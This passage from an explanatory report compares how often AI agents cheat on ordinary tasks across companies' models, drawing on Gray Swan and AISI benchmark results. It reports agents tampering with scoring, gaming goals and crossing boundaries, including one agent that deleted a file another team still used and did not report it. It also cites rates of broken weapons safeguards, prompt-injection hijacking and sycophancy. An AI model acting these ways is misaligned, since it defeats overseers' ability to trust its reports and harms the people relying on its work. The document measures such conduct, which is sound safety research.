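The benchmarks in Current Harms test each company's flagship model, and a company's other models can behave quite differently. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, the highest rate among the 20 models tested.

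*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, in which Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

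The confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the 54.8-percentage-point gap between the two Google models. Even if the repeats added no information, leaving only 25 independent results per model, the gap would be about five times its standard error.

The comparison is not quite fair to Google, however. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an earlier generation and is probably smaller, since Google uses the name Flash for its faster, cheaper models. Some of the gap may therefore come from progress in training, or from a small model's limited ability to follow complicated rules. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen are closer in age, and Gray Swan dates its reports on them only six days apart. Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Neon, but with so few scenarios the difference could be partly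 luck. Anthropic's models also differ, with Claude Opus 5 cheating in 14.1% of runs, over three times the rate of Opus 5.5.

If models from one company differ this much, one product is weak evidence about the company. Suppose, with an invented figure, that 30% of the variation between models comes from the company that made them and the rest from the particular model. A single model's score then has a reliability of 0.3 as a measure of the company. The average of m models has a reliability of

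0.3m / (1 + 0.3(m − 1))

which is 0.68 for five models. So an observer should look at as many of a developer's models as possible before judging the developer. OpenAI's results are more uniform than Google's, since its models took the first four places, and they tell an observer correspondingly more.

Earlier tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found much smaller differences between models from the same company. AISI counted a model as cheating when it went beyond the scope of a cybersecurity task or broke an explicit rule. An automated monitor read the records and may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. A Chinese-language article by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, gives the results from July 2026. Three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and two Anthropic models in 7.8% and 9.1%. Here the company seems to matter more than the model. But although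 Anthropic did better than OpenAI in these tests, OpenAI did better in Gray Swan's December tests, which used newer models and different tasks.

Gray Swan has a possible conflict of interest. Its co-founder Zico (Jeremy) Kolter testified at the Musk trial as an OpenAI director, and OpenAI's models came out best. The company also sells private evaluations to AI developers. But it pays for its public tests itself, has a written conflict-of-interest policy, and publishes results for each model and environment, so outsiders can at least look for signs of bias.

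The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is a version of the carry-over view about models instead of companies. Anthropic's research on models that learned to cheat in training gives it some support. Even if the headline is true of models in general, a company whose model cheats may still test properly for catastrophic risk.

Gray Swan's other tests allow a small check because their results include how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with weapons.

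| Model | Cheating | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The three models rank in the same order each time, as the carry-over view predicts. But two random rankings of three models would match one time in six, and two of these models come from the same company. Google's newest models were among the strongest on another test, which measured whether hidden instructions in a web page or document can hijack an agent.

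Gray Swan has tested the weapons safeguards of 54 models, and it also measures sycophancy, such as GPT-4o's flattery of users. Researchers could use these results to check whether developers whose models flatter users also have weaker weapons safeguards.
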